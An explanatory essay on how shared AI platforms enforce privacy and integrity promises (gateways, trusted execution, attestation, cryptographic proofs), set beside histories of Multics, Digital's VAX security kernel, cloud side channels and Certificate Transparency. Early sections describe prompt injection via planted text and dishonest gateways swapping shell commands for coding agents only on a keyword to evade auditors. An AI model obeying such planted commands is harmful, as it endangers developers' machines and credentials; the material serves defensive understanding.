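# Safety and privacy guarantees built into shared AI platforms, and how they hold up at scale

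## How a shared AI platform works and what it can promise

A shared AI platform is a service that runs AI models for many customers, called tenants, on the same machines. Most people and companies don't have the specialised chips (accelerators, mostly GPUs), data and engineers needed to run a large language model themselves. Instead, they send prompts over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model, and pay for the answers by the token (a word or piece of a word). Many customers reach providers through a gateway, an intermediary that takes requests through one interface and forwards them to several providers. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model.

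Sharing makes all this affordable, but the customer sees only the text they send and the text they get back. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the customer cannot tell from the reply which model wrote it or whether the provider cut it short. The reply also doesn't show who else read the prompt. Platforms address this with platform guarantees, which are promises about safety or privacy that a shared service makes to its users and undertakes to enforce.

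### One prompt, there and back

When clinic staff use an app to summarise a patient's letter, the app builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the letter and perhaps some documents it has looked up. The developer can read and change the whole prompt. Anyone whose text ends up in it can too, to some extent, because the model receives instructions and documents as one undivided sequence of tokens, and a sentence planted in a web page can work as a command. In *From Models to Services*, a review of security research on AI services, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) find nothing in current models that enforces a boundary between instructions and documents.

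The app then sends the prompt to a provider or to a gateway. The connection uses TLS, the encryption that secures websites, but a gateway ends the app's TLS session and opens another one to the provider. Between the two sessions, the gateway holds everything in plain text, including the prompt, the answer, the credentials in the traffic, and any commands from the model for the app to run. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest gateway operator could exploit this. The operator could collect the credentials, or replace a shell command in an answer with another, which a coding agent would then run on the developer's machine. The operator could also make the swap only when a certain keyword appears, so that an auditor with a limited set of test requests would see nothing wrong.

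*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, or gateways. Nine (2%) inserted malicious commands and 18 (4%) misused credentials in transit, though these rates may not hold for the large commercial gateways. Honest operators are also at risk. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that many gateways run on, and these harvested credentials and wallets.

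Software at the provider's interface checks who is sending the request, applies rate limits and content policies, and counts tokens for billing. Here the provider can read the letter, copy it to a log, alter it, or pass it to a cheaper model than the one the clinic ordered. Two companies are often involved at this stage, since clouds such as Amazon's and Google's also offer models that other firms built, and each company may want to keep something from the other. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, therefore treats the model's owner and the service provider that hosts it as separate parties.

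Next, the serving software collects requests from several tenants into one batch. It usually also keeps a prefix cache of intermediate results, which lets it skip work when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. Neither mechanism lets another tenant open the clinic's letter, but an unusually fast answer suggests that somebody has already sent a prompt with the same beginning. A leak like this, through timing or size rather than the intended output, is called a side channel.

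The accelerator needs the prompt, the answer and the model's weights (its learned values) in unencrypted form to do its arithmetic. On an ordinary server, anyone with full control of the operating system can access them.

The answer returns by the same route, past the same parties, and an eavesdropper on the network can sometimes infer its contents without breaking any encryption. Many services stream an answer one token per encrypted packet, and the length of the packet reveals the length of the token. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Weiss and colleagues trained a model to guess the text from packet lengths alone. The model reconstructed 29% of the responses in commercial assistants' traffic and identified the topic of 55%.

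### Five promises

One promise platforms make is that no customer will learn what another sent, either by reading it or by inferring it from a side channel.

Shared AI platforms can offer two easily confused levels of privacy from the operator. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider reads the prompt to answer it but promises not to store the prompt or the answer. Under confidential inference, the model runs inside isolated hardware that prevents the provider from reading the prompt. One forgotten log file is enough to break a ZDR promise. Confidential inference is harder to break, but it costs more to build and requires some checking by the customer.

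Service integrity means that the platform serves the model the customer contracted for and bills for usage as agreed. Customers may pay for tokens they don't see, because some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer.

The provider also promises that its safety limits will stay in force regardless of who resells the model or holds the account. The model will keep refusing certain requests, and customers will follow the provider's rules of use. Lastly, a platform may promise to keep records of which model, settings and policy were used for a given answer, so that the answer can be checked later.

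A platform can't offer all five in full because some of them conflict. ZDR rules out keeping a complete record of prompts, and a provider that cannot read prompts cannot check them for misuse.

### From contract to statistical test

The ways of enforcing these promises can be ranked only roughly from weak to strong, because they don't all protect the same thing.

A contract adds almost nothing to the cost of each request and can cover anything lawyers can put into words, but it does not physically prevent anyone from breaking it. The clinic must trust the provider's management, staff and subcontractors, and it can sue over a breach only after finding out about it.

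A software setting acts on every request. It may be a switch that turns off logging, a routing rule that avoids providers who store prompts, or a separate cache for each tenant. The clinic still has to trust the provider to build the setting correctly, connect it to every system that handles the prompt, and leave it on. Settings usually add little overhead, but separate caches lose the main benefit of sharing prefixes.

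A provider can have an outside auditor check its guarantees. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff have no way into customers' machines, and wrote that guarantee into its service terms. It then had the claim examined by NCC Group, a security consultancy, which reported in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite this example and concede that outsiders find such controls hard to verify. Customers who rely on an audit have to trust the auditor as well as the provider, and trust that the system still matches the one the auditor examined. Audits require fees and staff time, which a large platform can spread over all its customers.

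A customer can run a statistical test without anyone's permission. It sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a copy of the model that it knows to be genuine, then checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The customer pays for the queries and for running the copy. It has to trust whoever published the copy and assume that the endpoint doesn't recognise test traffic and treat it better. With a closed model, the customer has no copy to run and can only compare the endpoint with its own past answers. This may reveal a change, but it cannot establish which model the endpoint was originally running. Statistical tests also cannot verify the bill or show what happened to the prompt.

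### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The chip protects that memory, typically by encrypting it. It also blocks access by the operating system and disables debugging tools. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, describes a common form in which an entire virtual machine runs inside the TEE.

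Isolation alone is of little use to a remote customer. Bursell, who heads an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives an example in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. He wants a man called Phil to run a program for him but doesn't trust him, so he asks Phil to run it inside a TEE. Phil says he has, but Bursell still has to take his word for it. Attestation replaces Phil's word with a statement, signed by the hardware, identifying the code running in the TEE.

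Suppose the clinic's letter is to go to a model on Phil's server.

1. Phil starts a TEE and loads the serving software into it.
2. The chip computes a hash of what he loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one bit of the software differs, and this particular one is the measurement.
3. The software in the TEE creates two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key, which never leaves the TEE, can decrypt it.
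4. The clinic's app sends a fresh random number. The hardware puts the number, the measurement and the public key into one document and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia.
5. The app checks the signature, makes sure that the random number is its own (otherwise Phil could replay an old document) and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
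6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the letter with the public key and sends it. Phil's server passes along scrambled data. The TEE decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the summary for the way back.

To confirm the measurement that the app expects, somebody must read the source code, compile it, and get the same hash that the chip reports. This works only if the build process gives identical output every time. Without this check, attestation proves very little, because it establishes the identity of the code and not whether the code is benign, as Xie and colleagues put it. If Phil's software sent him a copy of every letter, its measurement would still be valid and its signature genuine.

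Privacy also depends on where the prompt is decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the provider decrypts the prompt when it arrives, then forwards it to the TEE. Such a TEE may protect the model's weights from theft, but the provider has already had the letter in plain text. A provider can therefore truthfully say that its model runs in a TEE even if the TEE doesn't keep the patient's information private from the provider.

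The accelerator complicates this further because it is a separate device from the main processor. Nvidia's H100 and similar GPUs have their own TEE, and the processor's TEE re-encrypts the letter before sending it to the GPU. With an older accelerator, engineers can give only the processor's TEE access to the connection, but the letter then crosses it unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach "not airtight".

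Commercial products have made these steps routine. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers of its Model Vault Encrypted can check a deployment before sending it any data. A program on the customer's side checks the evidence from AMD machines, while a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence from Intel machines. Intel therefore makes the chip and also checks its evidence. This adds less risk than it might seem to, because the customer already depends on Intel's signing key. The root of trust is a chip or key that must be trustworthy for every later check to be valid.

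The root of trust is one part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. This base includes the chip, the code in the TEE, the tools that built the code, and the customer's checking program. Its size varies greatly. Xie and colleagues built an attested gateway whose trusted path is 851 lines of code, whereas a full model server relies on an operating system and large machine-learning libraries, any of which may have flaws.

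These protections add little delay. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, chose a TEE for their private chat system because the alternatives either worsened the answers or ran several orders of magnitude slower. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, Zhou and colleagues reported a slowdown below 7% for most queries and close to zero for large models and long texts. The attested gateway adds about six milliseconds per request.

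### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights, and attaches to its answers a proof that the committed model produced them. Solberg notes that anyone can check such a proof at any later time without having the weights, and that the proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions. The customer still needs a reason to believe that the committed weights are the ones it wanted.

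Computational overhead has kept proofs out of everyday use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype meant to let users catch, among other things, a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve handles Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, however, each proof checks a single token. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

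Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies from smaller models. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the proof is 134.8 mebibytes and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Exact proofs need whole-number arithmetic, so Sable proves a converted version of the model. The converted and original versions of the 32-billion-parameter model agree on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores are much less affected, staying within 1.7 points on two other models.

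These measures do not stop the provider from reading a user's prompt. Homomorphic encryption can, because it lets a server compute on data that it cannot decrypt, but it is still too slow for a chat service. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing a 128-token prompt, about a short paragraph, with an 8-billion-parameter model took 366.4 seconds on an H100, down from 1,651.9 seconds with an earlier design. The paper's security argument also assumes that the server follows the protocol, which is what a proof of inference is meant to establish.

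### Who can switch the protections on

A clinic might want at least attested hardware, but it can get this only if the provider agrees. The review by Zhou and colleagues shows how general this problem is.

A search of four databases for work up to June 2026 found 2,316 records. Removing duplicates, screening abstracts and reading 268 papers in full left 91 studies. Following citations and searching again on thinly covered topics added 29. Of the resulting 120 studies, 52 cover attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks, and 50 cover defences. The first author classified every study and the second independently classified 30 of them, with fair to very good agreement.

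Of the 120 studies, 53 (44.2%) deal with the model's behaviour, meaning whether it follows its provider's policy under pressure from users or planted text. Sixteen (13.3%) deal with service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. The real imbalance is probably larger, because the reviewers collected only a representative sample of the work on behaviour but tried to collect everything on the neglected subjects.

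Twenty of the 50 defences treat the provider as the adversary. Ten of these rest on hardware or cryptography, and customers cannot adopt any of the ten on their own, because a TEE or a proof has to run where the model runs. Customers can adopt six of the twenty themselves: five methods of disguising a prompt before sending it, which hide names better than meaning, and one statistical test. The attested gateway of Xie and colleagues does not need the provider's help, but it protects against the gateway's operator, and the provider still reads the prompt. A customer could also rent confidential hardware and run an openly published model on it, but the customer would then be its own provider and no longer a user of a shared platform in the sense used here.

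Zhou and colleagues reviewed seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that entitles customers to verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used.

So the customer has to judge a platform by its promises and whatever evidence it chooses to share. It helps to ask what exactly the platform promised, what enforced the promise, who other than the platform could check it, and how growth, cost pressure and additional vendors affected it. These questions apply to an early time-sharing computer as well as to an AI gateway in December 2026. The first three answers can all be good on the day a service opens, but the promise can become harder to keep as the service grows. The clinic's letter passed through one gateway and one provider, but a larger gateway may forward requests to dozens of providers, each with its own logs, settings and chips, and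 its promise to customers then has to hold at every one of them.

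## Secure time-sharing computers and the cancelled VAX security kernel

A time-sharing computer switches between its users' programs many times a second, so that each user seems to have the machine to themselves. Before these systems spread in the 1960s, most computers ran jobs in batches, and US defence agencies could protect secret work by locking the computer in a vault. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, describes how time-sharing made that protection inadequate. For example, the Air Force's Military Airlift Command carried mostly ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. By 1970 it wanted to handle both kinds of work on one mainframe, even though some of the users had no security clearance. A Defense Department task force had already concluded that no existing technology could do this safely.

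### Rings in Multics

One promising candidate was Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell, whose designers had made security a basic goal. They arranged programs in numbered protection rings. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, ran in ring 0, and users' programs ran in higher-numbered rings. The system stopped a program from reading or changing anything reserved for a lower-numbered ring. A program that needed the supervisor to do something, such as open a file, had to call it at a fixed entry point (a gate) and pass arguments specifying the request.

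The supervisor must check the arguments a caller passes to it because it has more power than the caller. A user who can't overwrite a password file might give the supervisor that file's address and ask it to store a result there. On the first Multics machine, software checked the arguments, and that software had a bug. Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, checked them in hardware.

Karger and Schell, then both Air Force officers, attacked Multics for the service and reported the results in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They found significant vulnerabilities, although Multics was more secure than other systems of its day. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they considered the individual flaws much less important than their demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection from within.

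Karger and Schell also described a trap door, or hidden way in, planted through the compiler. Most of the ring 0 supervisor was written in PL/1, which a compiler translates into machine code. If an attacker adds a trap door only to the machine code, nobody can find it by reading the source, but recompiling removes it. Karger and Schell pointed out that an altered compiler could put it back each time, even if the owners recompiled the entire system. For the same reason, customers who compare an attested measurement with published source code still depend on a compiler that hasn't been altered.

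Schell nevertheless persuaded an Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon to buy Multics for a limited job, in which programmers with Secret clearances would share a machine that held Top Secret data. This was a much easier problem than the Airlift Command's because all the users had clearances.

### Signalling through a shared machine

Rings and file permissions control which data a program can open. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a program that must be given the data, such as a service written by somebody else that needs a customer's confidential input to produce an answer. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing that input to the service's owner. Lampson observed that a customer can see wrong output when a service does bad work, but a leak generally leaves no evidence.

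The service can leak data in obvious ways, such as writing it to a file or storing it until the service's owner next calls. It can also encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner gets a copy. Even permission to read a file can be enough to leak data. If the system prevents one program from writing a file while another is reading it, the service can open and close the file in a pattern, which the owner can detect by trying to write to the file.

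The hardest leaks to stop use timing. Suppose the service is sending the bits 1011 to an accomplice program on the same processor. For each 1 it computes hard for a second, and for each 0 it sits idle. The accomplice repeatedly runs a short loop that takes 10 milliseconds on a quiet machine and 15 on a busy one. It records 15, 10, 15 and 15, which it decodes as 1011. At one bit a second, a 128-bit encryption key takes just over two minutes. Other users' work will disturb some readings, but the sender can repeat each bit until the accomplice can read it reliably. Lampson noted that a suitable code will get the message through if the sender has any effect on the machine's performance, however small.

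Lampson called such a path a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. Later writers also apply the term to tricks with stored data, such as the file lock. Forbidding the service to call any other program would not be practical, since even its ordinary use of the disk and memory has visible effects. Lampson proposed instead that a trusted supervisor make those effects match a pattern set by the customer, by slowing the service down or adding unneeded disk accesses. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how many bits could escape. In a 1975 comment on the paper, Steven Lipner, then a security researcher at the MITRE Corporation, judged that the storage leaks could be closed with little overhead but that closing the timing leaks would reduce performance unreasonably.

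### The reference monitor and the Orange Book

Meanwhile, an Air Force panel had described in 1972 what a trustworthy supervisor should look like. Its central part was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to information against a security policy. Programs must not be able to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and it must be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. Schell called an implementation of this idea a security kernel.

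The military wanted a mandatory policy, meaning one that users couldn't waive. Every file has a classification *l* and every running program has a clearance *c*. A program may read a file only if *c* ≥ *l*, and may write to it only if *l* ≥ *c*. The second rule guards against leaks by malicious programs. If a general with Top Secret clearance runs one by mistake, it can read whatever the general can, but it can't copy any of it into a file that people with lower clearances can open. Ordinary file permissions wouldn't prevent the copying, because they let the general, and so any program the general runs, share files freely.

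The rules were awkward in practice. Lipner cites a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which a military message system built on them was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs, but each exemption weakened the mathematical case that the whole system was secure.

The Air Force, the research agency ARPA and Honeywell tried to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, but their funding arrangements collapsed in 1976. The Defense Department then turned from commissioning secure systems to grading commercial ones. It published its criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983, and a centre within the National Security Agency (NSA) did the grading. Staff there expected companies to start in the lower classes and move up as customers bought more secure products. Lipner's yearly figures total 76 completed evaluations, including repeat evaluations of some products, and few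 were in classes near the top.

| Class | What it mainly added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Mandatory security labels | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A proof, using approved software tools, that the specification fits the model | 4 |

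Even the modest security classes could require a trade-off with performance. IBM's RACF, an add-on for its mainframes, got only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this safeguard would slow the system too much. A competing product included it and earned C2.

A1 required a proof about the design but not the code, so a system could have a correct specification and a program that departed from it. The Orange Book described a higher class covering code as a future goal, but in the 1980s a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines a day, and fewer than 200 people could do the work. A1 also required a formal search for covert channels and a secure way of delivering the software, so that customers could be sure they had the evaluated version. The National Research Council's *Computers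 at Risk* (1991) cautioned that the Orange Book was still not a complete basis for security.

### What Digital built

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, conceived an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981. One of the designers was Paul Karger, who had attacked Multics for the Air Force. He and four colleagues published a retrospective on the system in 1991.

Digital's engineers built a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that makes one computer behave like several, instead of writing a new operating system. Each virtual machine ran one of Digital's existing operating systems, VMS or ULTRIX, so customers could keep their applications. The monitor was itself the security kernel. It was meant to guarantee that virtual machines stayed isolated and shared data only as their security labels allowed. A Secret and a Top Secret virtual machine could run side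 by side, and an intruder who defeated VMS's security in the Secret machine would still have to get past the kernel to reach the Top Secret one.

The VAX was not designed to run virtual machines. It had four protection rings and VMS used all of them, which left none for the kernel. The engineers combined the two innermost rings of each virtual machine into one real ring, which freed a ring for the kernel. They also changed the processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions, so that sensitive operations would transfer control to the kernel. To limit timing channels, they made every clock available to a virtual machine slightly unreliable, a technique they called fuzzy time. The accomplice in the earlier example would then struggle to tell 10 milliseconds from 15. This was Lampson's less demanding alternative, since it reduced the flow of information without stopping it.

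The team built the kernel in layers and had a research prototype running by 1984. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. One specialist proving two to six statements a day would have needed roughly 33 to 100 years to prove the code, so a proof of the design was the most anyone could reasonably expect. The extra layer slowed the system somewhat, but the designers reported that it ran well enough for them to do much of the kernel's development in virtual machines running on the kernel itself. Full trials at outside sites began in late 1989 and went very well.

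The assurance work was less complete than the kernel itself. The team never finished the top-level formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines, and they admitted that the proof work and the programming should have been more closely coupled. They were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital withdrew it before the evaluators could decide.

### Why Digital cancelled it

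Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 and never sold the kernel. Lipner, by then the manager responsible, decided that the market was too small and that cancelling would cost less than supporting an unprofitable product.

To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The kernel also ran on VAX models near the end of their life, which were slow and expensive compared with newer ones. It was a time-sharing system, but much of the world had moved to workstations, where each user has a separate machine. These weaknesses came largely from the security work, which took nine years while the rest of the industry moved on. Digital had plans to fix them but didn't expect sales to cover the cost.

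Export controls further weakened the business case. The State Department restricted exports of operating systems rated B3 or A1 so tightly that even sales to close NATO allies would have been difficult. Digital never tested that forecast by trying to sell the kernel abroad, and some people on the project thought there were enough buyers anyway. The main account of the decision to cancel also comes from Lipner, who made it.

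Honeywell's experience supports him, though. Its SCOMP was the first system to reach A1, but the original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add 5% more business over B3 at best. Government agencies kept putting strong security requirements into their requests for proposals and then waiving them. Lipner writes that commercial customers didn't need mandatory labels and wouldn't use them. Ethernet and newer hardware would have made the kernel a better product but would not have created customers willing to pay for A1.

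By the late 1980s the government was promoting C2 instead, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and got many more products evaluated. But the ratings poorly predicted how well a product would resist attack. When independent researchers began finding security holes in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones.

### The same problem in public clouds

Virtual machines returned in the 2000s as the basis of public clouds. Amazon's EC2 service, launched in 2006, rented them to anyone with a credit card and placed different customers' machines on the same servers. The virtual machine monitors, now usually called hypervisors, had undergone no evaluation comparable to A1. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws advice on layering, minimization and verification from Digital's project.

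In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and three colleagues tested whether an EC2 customer could find a chosen victim and spy on it. They rented many virtual machines to work out how Amazon's internal network addresses related to each machine's type and location. They then launched more machines in the same zone shortly after a target started, and used network measurements to check whether any were on the same server. For a few dollars, they had about a 40% chance of landing on the target's server.

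Once there, the attacker could measure how busy the processor's cache was. This small, fast memory holds recently used data, and neighbours compete for space in it. On EC2, these measurements roughly showed how much traffic a neighbouring web server was getting. On a similar machine in their laboratory, the researchers could detect the timing of a neighbour's keystrokes, which can help an attacker guess a password. Unlike Lampson's sender, these victims leaked information unintentionally, just by using a shared machine. A tenant of a language-model server can similarly reveal an earlier prompt through a shared prefix cache. The researchers recommended letting customers pay extra for a server not shared with other customers.

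Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws made public in January 2018, went much further because they exposed the contents of memory. Modern processors carry out some instructions before determining whether they should run. If they shouldn't have run, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache. With Meltdown, which affected most Intel processors of the time, a program tried to read a byte of the operating system's memory. Before the processor blocked the read, the program used the byte to choose which of 256 places in its own memory to load. It then timed a read from each place, and the fast one revealed the byte's value.

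Spectre instead makes the processor run the victim's own code ahead of time on secret data, and it affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, used a version of it to read a host computer's memory from inside a virtual machine at about 1,500 bytes a second. An A1-style proof could easily have missed both flaws, because the processors returned the results their specifications required and leaked data only through timing.

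Operating-system makers countered Meltdown by making most of the system's memory inaccessible while a user's program runs, which slowed down programs that call the system often. Spectre has been harder to fix because it exploits the guesses modern processors make to run faster.

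## Web certificates: many issuers, one failure, and public logs

Digital's security kernel came from one company, but many companies guarantee that websites are genuine, and for years outsiders could hardly tell how careful each one was.

To open an encrypted connection to a bank, a browser needs the bank's public key, but an impostor could send its own key instead. The bank therefore sends a certificate, a small file signed by a certificate authority that links the bank's domain name to its public key. Before signing, the authority makes the applicant prove control of the domain, for example by adding a random value to the domain's address records. Authorities keep their most important keys, the root keys, in vault-like facilities and use them to certify the intermediate keys that sign everyday certificates. The browser follows this chain of signatures to a root on its built-in list, which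 the browser's maker controls.

The signatures prove that an authority approved the pairing of name and key, but not that it checked the applicant properly. Nearly every authority can sign for any domain, so Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* describes each one as a single point of failure for the whole web. A bank gains little by choosing a careful authority if an attacker can get a certificate for the bank's domain from a careless one. Suppose there are 100 authorities, each with a 99% chance of avoiding a serious failure in a given year. If failures are independent, the chance that all 100 avoid one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

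### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries, and the Dutch government used its certificates for online services. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into its public web servers. The eight servers that managed its certificates had no direct internet connection, but the intruder reached them on 1 July by tunnelling through other machines. The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security firm Fox-IT, identified 531 false certificates. According to SC Media's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, the company had protected critical servers with weak passwords and left some without anti-virus software.

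DigiNotar's staff discovered the problem on 19 July, after repairing an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. They revoked the false certificates they knew of and, by the end of the month, believed they had contained the intrusion. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

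DigiNotar's staff had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. For weeks, somebody used it to intercept Google traffic in Iran, probably by corrupting the servers that translate domain names into network addresses. Many browsers check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's records of these checks contained 298,140 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't make the check.

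On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. The false certificate would have passed the standard check, but it failed an extra check that Google had added to Chrome for Google's own certificates.

The investigators could not establish how many other false certificates existed, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the servers the intruder controlled. No one could reliably tell genuine certificates from false ones. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not yet done so followed. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, just over three weeks after the forum post.

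### How a public log works

Three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, responded by designing Certificate Transparency, in which authorities enter their certificates in public logs so that a site's owner can see every certificate issued in the site's name. The logs don't prevent false certificates. Educated Guesswork explains that prevention is hard because outsiders can't directly verify who is entitled to a domain name, and somebody must have discretion to help owners who lose their keys.

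transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* sets out the procedure:

1. The authority checks the applicant and sends a precertificate to several logs. This contains the same information as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the site.
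4. The browser checks the authority's signature and the timestamps. Chrome and Apple's Safari both require timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Monitors, which anyone can run, download new entries and alert site owners to certificates for their domains.

Under these rules, browsers would have rejected DigiNotar's false Google certificate unless the intruder had logged it, in which case Google could have seen it within about a day.

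A log that its operator could quietly edit would be little better than DigiNotar's own records. Certificate Transparency therefore uses a hash tree (or Merkle tree). Suppose a log holds four certificates. Its software hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. Hashing h₁₂ and h₃₄ together gives the root hash, which would change if any certificate changed. The operator signs and publishes this root hash.

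An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For the third certificate, the operator supplies only h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the certificate to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the signed root.

An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes, because each additional hash allows the log to be twice as long. For a billion entries, log₂ *n* is about 29.9, so the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Doubling the log to two billion entries adds 32 bytes.

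A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The operator supplies one hash that covers the three new entries. The checker combines it with the old root and should get the new root. If the operator had deleted or altered one of the first four certificates, the results would not match. Other sizes can require more hashes, but never more than log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, where *n* is the number of entries in the newer log. For a billion entries, the limit is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

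The operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log. A victim's browser would get the version with the false certificate, the site's owner would get one without it, and each version would pass both kinds of check. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove the fraud, but somebody would have to obtain and compare them. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Requiring timestamps from two logs makes this fraud harder if different organisations run them.

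The same method can record other kinds of data, and Apple later used it for the software on its AI servers.

### Why authorities complied

An authority that issues a false certificate on purpose has no reason to log it, so browsers must reject unlogged certificates. Otherwise, the logs would reveal only honest mistakes. Google's Chrome browser began requiring logging in January 2015 for Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the identity of the organisation behind the site. In 2018 Google extended the requirement to all newly issued certificates.

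Certificate authorities have a strong commercial reason to log their certificates, because browsers show error pages for unlogged ones and authorities cannot sell certificates that produce errors. Browsers apply this rule automatically at each connection, unlike the US agencies that waived their own security requirements. Website owners don't have to change their servers or pay extra for a more secure product.

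### Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an EV precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and announced it four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015). The precertificate came from an internal test and was valid for one day.

Symantec then disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Google expressed concern that Symantec could not determine the size of the problem even after an audit. Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

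In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs for certificates containing words such as "test" or "example". He found about 270 suspicious ones from several authorities. His report, kept in Mozilla's public records, begins with certificates for example.com that Symantec issued in July 2016. Google's earlier penalty, the full logging requirement, had taken effect six weeks before, so it probably helped expose them.

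Symantec traced 127 of the certificates to CrossCert, a South Korean partner that could check applicants and issue certificates on its behalf. In *RA Program Misissuances*, Symantec explained that its software had flagged the certificates but CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to override the flags. CrossCert's most recent audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, and all 127 certificates dated from outside that period. The audit also excluded, to save money, some of the authorities under which CrossCert could issue certificates, and the auditor's report did not mention the exclusion.

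The logs had revealed suspicious certificates, but browser makers needed Symantec's documents to find out why it had failed to prevent them. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* shows that Symantec had four such partners and relied mainly on audits to supervise them. One partner had never been audited against the industry's basic rules for website certificates. An audit of another found that inadequately trained people were issuing certificates. Symantec had to recheck more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert and review the records for over 20,000 from the other partners. Mozilla attributed the lack of similar trouble elsewhere to luck.

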